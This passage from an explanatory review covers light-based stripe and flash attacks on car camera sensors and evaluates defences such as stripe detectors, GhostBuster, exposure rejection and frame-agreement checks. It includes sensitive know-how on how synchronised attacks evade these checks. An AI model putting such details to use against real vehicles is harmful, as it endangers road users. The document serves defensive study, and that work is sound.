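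Flicker reduction can lower the range of brightness that a sensor records. All About Circuits' *Automotive Image Sensor Eliminates Flicker from LED Traffic Lights* describes a 5-megapixel sensor with a range of 140 decibels, or "over 110" when it also reduces flicker. On the scale normally used for image sensors, that is a drop from a ratio of 10 million to 1 to about 320,000 to 1. The lower range is still wide, but the difference could matter when a car leaves a tunnel into bright sunshine.

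Buyers have had no agreed way to compare such sensors. Wittpahl (2021) discusses proposed test measures, including one that reaches 1.0 if the camera records the light level within a set tolerance in every frame. Testing is difficult because LED lamps have no standard flicker rate or duty cycle. Image Engineering's *What is flicker in image quality?* reports that an industry group is developing a measure called modulation mitigation probability, which is to be the main measure in a test standard.

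A sensor that scores well on such a flicker test might still be vulnerable to an attack, because the tests imitate the regular pulses of ordinary lamps, whereas an attacker chooses a signal for its effect on a model. An exposure split into fragments also averages out flicker less thoroughly than a continuous one, because it misses the light between the fragments. No published study appears to have measured a stripe attack on a sensor with flicker reduction switched on.

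### What cars use now

It is unclear how many cars have these sensors. Guo and colleagues report that Tesla and Baidu's Apollo platform use CMOS cameras, and most CMOS sensors have rolling shutters. Pavlitska and colleagues say the laser attack on traffic lights assumes that rolling shutters are widespread in self-driving cars. The manufacturers' documents show that flicker-reducing sensors are available, but there seem to be no public figures for the share of new cars that have them, or that use global shutters in their driving cameras.

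Researchers could not fully answer the question from the sensors' sales figures either. If flicker reduction lowers the brightness range, a car maker may use it only in some conditions, so researchers would also need to know the camera's settings on the road.

### Detecting stripes

Köhler and colleagues added a stripe detector to existing object-detection networks. The first layer of such a network responds to simple features such as edges, and stripes produce many of these. The detector is a small branch attached to this layer, with 32 additional filters. It keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture, so the position of a stripe matters little. It then uses these responses to classify the picture as attacked or not.

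They trained only the new branch, using driving videos and about 6,500 stripe patterns from one surveillance camera. They kept some patterns and videos aside for a test on 3,560 frames:

| Object detector and underlying network | Correct decisions | Missed attacks | False alarms | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 98.8% | 32 | 10 | 0.57% |
| SSD, Inception v2 | 99.5% | 18 | 0 | 0.13% |
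| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | 99.6% | 7 | 9 | −0.11% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 25 | 11 | 1.38% |

The extra computing time is negligible, and the negative value is measurement noise. The researchers suggest adding the branch to existing systems through a software update.

The false alarms would still be a problem if the vehicle reacted to each one. There were 11 in 3,560 test frames, or about one every 11 seconds at 30 frames a second. The rate for frames without stripes must have been higher, because some of the test frames contained attacks. A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but a flickering street lamp might cause those too.

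The test frames were made the same way as the training frames, by adding stripes from one camera to ordinary video. The results therefore don't show how well the detector works on another camera or on stripes recorded together with the scene.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between simulated and real stripes when they developed GhostBuster, their defence for traffic sign software. A small network they trained on simulated stripes caught every attack in a simulated test set, but only 73.8% of attacks in sign images from their road tests. Köhler and colleagues' detector might lose accuracy in the same way.

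A simpler method worked better on the real images. It separates colour from brightness and looks for rows in which the colour changes in the same direction across most of the sign. It ignores the top and bottom fifths of the result to avoid mistaking the sign's borders for stripes. It caught 95.9% of the real attack images and raised false alarms on 1.5% of the normal ones. Because it relies on changes in colour, it might miss the black and white stripes that Fang and colleagues used against face recognition. The GhostBuster study did not test stripes of that kind.

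### Repairing the picture or training the model

A car that detects an attack still has to identify the sign, so GhostBuster passes suspicious images to a second network meant to remove the stripes. Guo and colleagues trained this network to convert images of striped signs to clean ones and clean ones to striped. It also had to recover the original image after converting it one way and then back, which makes it less likely to produce a different sign.

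After the repair, the classifier correctly read 70.8% of the real images it had misread. It also read every clean image correctly after the same processing, so a false alarm would probably do little harm. If detection and repair succeed independently, GhostBuster would correct about 68% of misread frames. Whether that is enough depends on how the car combines its readings.

Engineers could also train the classifier itself on striped images with the correct labels, a form of adversarial training. The camera would still record the stripes, but they would be less likely to change the classifier's answer. Guo and colleagues discuss this option but did not test it. They expect it to require a lot of data and warn that it may make the classifier less accurate on normal images. GhostBuster's learned detector did poorly on real images, which suggests that training on simulated stripes alone may not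 be enough.

### Rejecting a bad exposure

Software can defend against FLASH before the camera merges its exposures. Domeke and colleagues wrote a program that compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference. If one exposure differs too much, the program leaves it out or gives it almost no weight, and builds the picture from the others.

The researchers tested this on simulated night scenes with a short, a medium and a long exposure, and corrupted only the long one. The program detected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. It reduced the median brightness error of the finished picture from 60.46% to 12.60%.

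The researchers ran these tests in their own reconstruction software because commercial cameras don't give outsiders access to the separate exposures. The unoptimised program added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three frames at 30 frames a second. A version built into a camera's processor could be much faster, but nobody has measured one.

A real attack may also be harder to counter than the test was. The program rejects at most one exposure, but pulses can reach several. In the earlier example of a light that pulses every 10 milliseconds, the long exposure always includes some pulses, and in about 62% of frames the medium exposure includes one too. Rejecting the long exposure would often leave another corrupted exposure in the picture.

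Rejecting the long exposure also loses detail in dark areas. The program can restore the picture's overall brightness from the shorter exposures and still leave a pedestrian in dark clothing hard to see. The median brightness error does not measure this loss of detail. Harmless events, such as a sudden change in street lighting, could also cause the program to reject a useful exposure.

Domeke and colleagues suggest two further measures, which they did not test. A camera could vary the timing of its exposures slightly at random, so that regular pulses would not hit each one in the same way, but this might disturb other systems that expect regular frames. The camera could also light the scene with its own lamp to make the attacker's light relatively weaker. This would help only in some places.

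### Several cameras, maps and other sensors

A second camera with different timing would record different stripes, so the vehicle could detect the mismatch. It would then have to determine which camera to rely on, which Köhler and colleagues call difficult. They also consider extra cameras an expensive way to gain little security. The cost is less of an objection if a car already has them for other reasons.

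How a car uses its cameras can also limit the benefit of having more than one. Guo and colleagues cite Apollo's traffic light software, which uses a telephoto camera as its main camera and a wide-angle camera as a backup. An attacker could target the telephoto camera, and the backup would help only if the software detected that the main camera was wrong.

A car could check its camera's output against a map that contains traffic signs. Such maps are expensive to build and update, and may not cover rural roads. They are least useful where signs change often, and Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues note that maps often omit temporary speed limits at roadworks. A map can show where a traffic light is, but not which colour is lit.

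Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, do not use the camera's picture, so they can still detect a pedestrian or another car. But TIER IV's *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?* points out that only the camera can recognise the colour of a traffic light. Domeke and colleagues say that only the camera can read signs and tell the state of traffic lights, and that a car may keep relying on a damaged picture if the camera reports no fault. They left tests with several kinds of sensor for future work.

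### Checks across frames

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues' system accepts a speed limit sign only after tracking it for at least 15 frames, with the same reading in at least 80% of them. They designed this rule to avoid mistakes in ordinary traffic, not to stop attacks, but it would reject a wrong reading that appears only briefly.

The rule would be much less effective against a synchronised attack. In the GhostStripe road tests, the version that took its timing from the camera produced the attacker's chosen answer in about 83% of frames, while the version without that timing produced its most common wrong answer in about 50%. If frames were independent, the synchronised version would satisfy a rule of 12 matching frames out of 15 about 76% of the time, and the unsynchronised version about 2%. Real frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the difference.

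Waiting for frames to agree also delays the answer. The roadworks system runs at about 15 frames a second, so waiting for 15 frames takes about a second. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. In 35 minutes of test driving, the system never misread a speed limit and raised one false positive, but it found only 53.85% of the limits. The reported rates are consistent with 21 correct readings and 18 misses. The frame rule may explain some of the misses, but the researchers don't report how many.

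### Attackers who know the defence

GhostStripe comes closest to a tested attack on one of these defences, because it keeps the wrong answers it causes stable to avoid setting off an alarm. Guo and colleagues set their alarm for changing answers so strictly that it went off in 19.5% of normal sequences, but it still missed about 13.4% of attack runs synchronised with the camera. The alarm nearly always detected the unsynchronised attack, so it was much weaker against an attack designed to avoid it.

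The other defences haven't faced this kind of test. Köhler and colleagues, the GhostBuster team and Domeke and colleagues measured their defences against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In a fairer test, the attacker would have a copy of the defence and optimise the light signal to fool both the defence and the model. Until someone does this, detection rates of 96% or 99% apply only to the attacks that the researchers recorded or simulated.

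Differences between cameras have not been tested in this way either, though they do hinder attackers. Yan and colleagues consider it difficult to find one set of attack settings that works on all cameras, because cameras run at different frame rates. But manufacturers choose row times and frame rates for picture quality and cost, and often publish them. An attacker can measure any unpublished values on a camera of the same model.

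Cars fitted with the same camera model all have nearly the same camera timing. But a random row order could still protect a camera whose design the attacker knew completely, if the sensor chose a new, unpredictable order for every frame.
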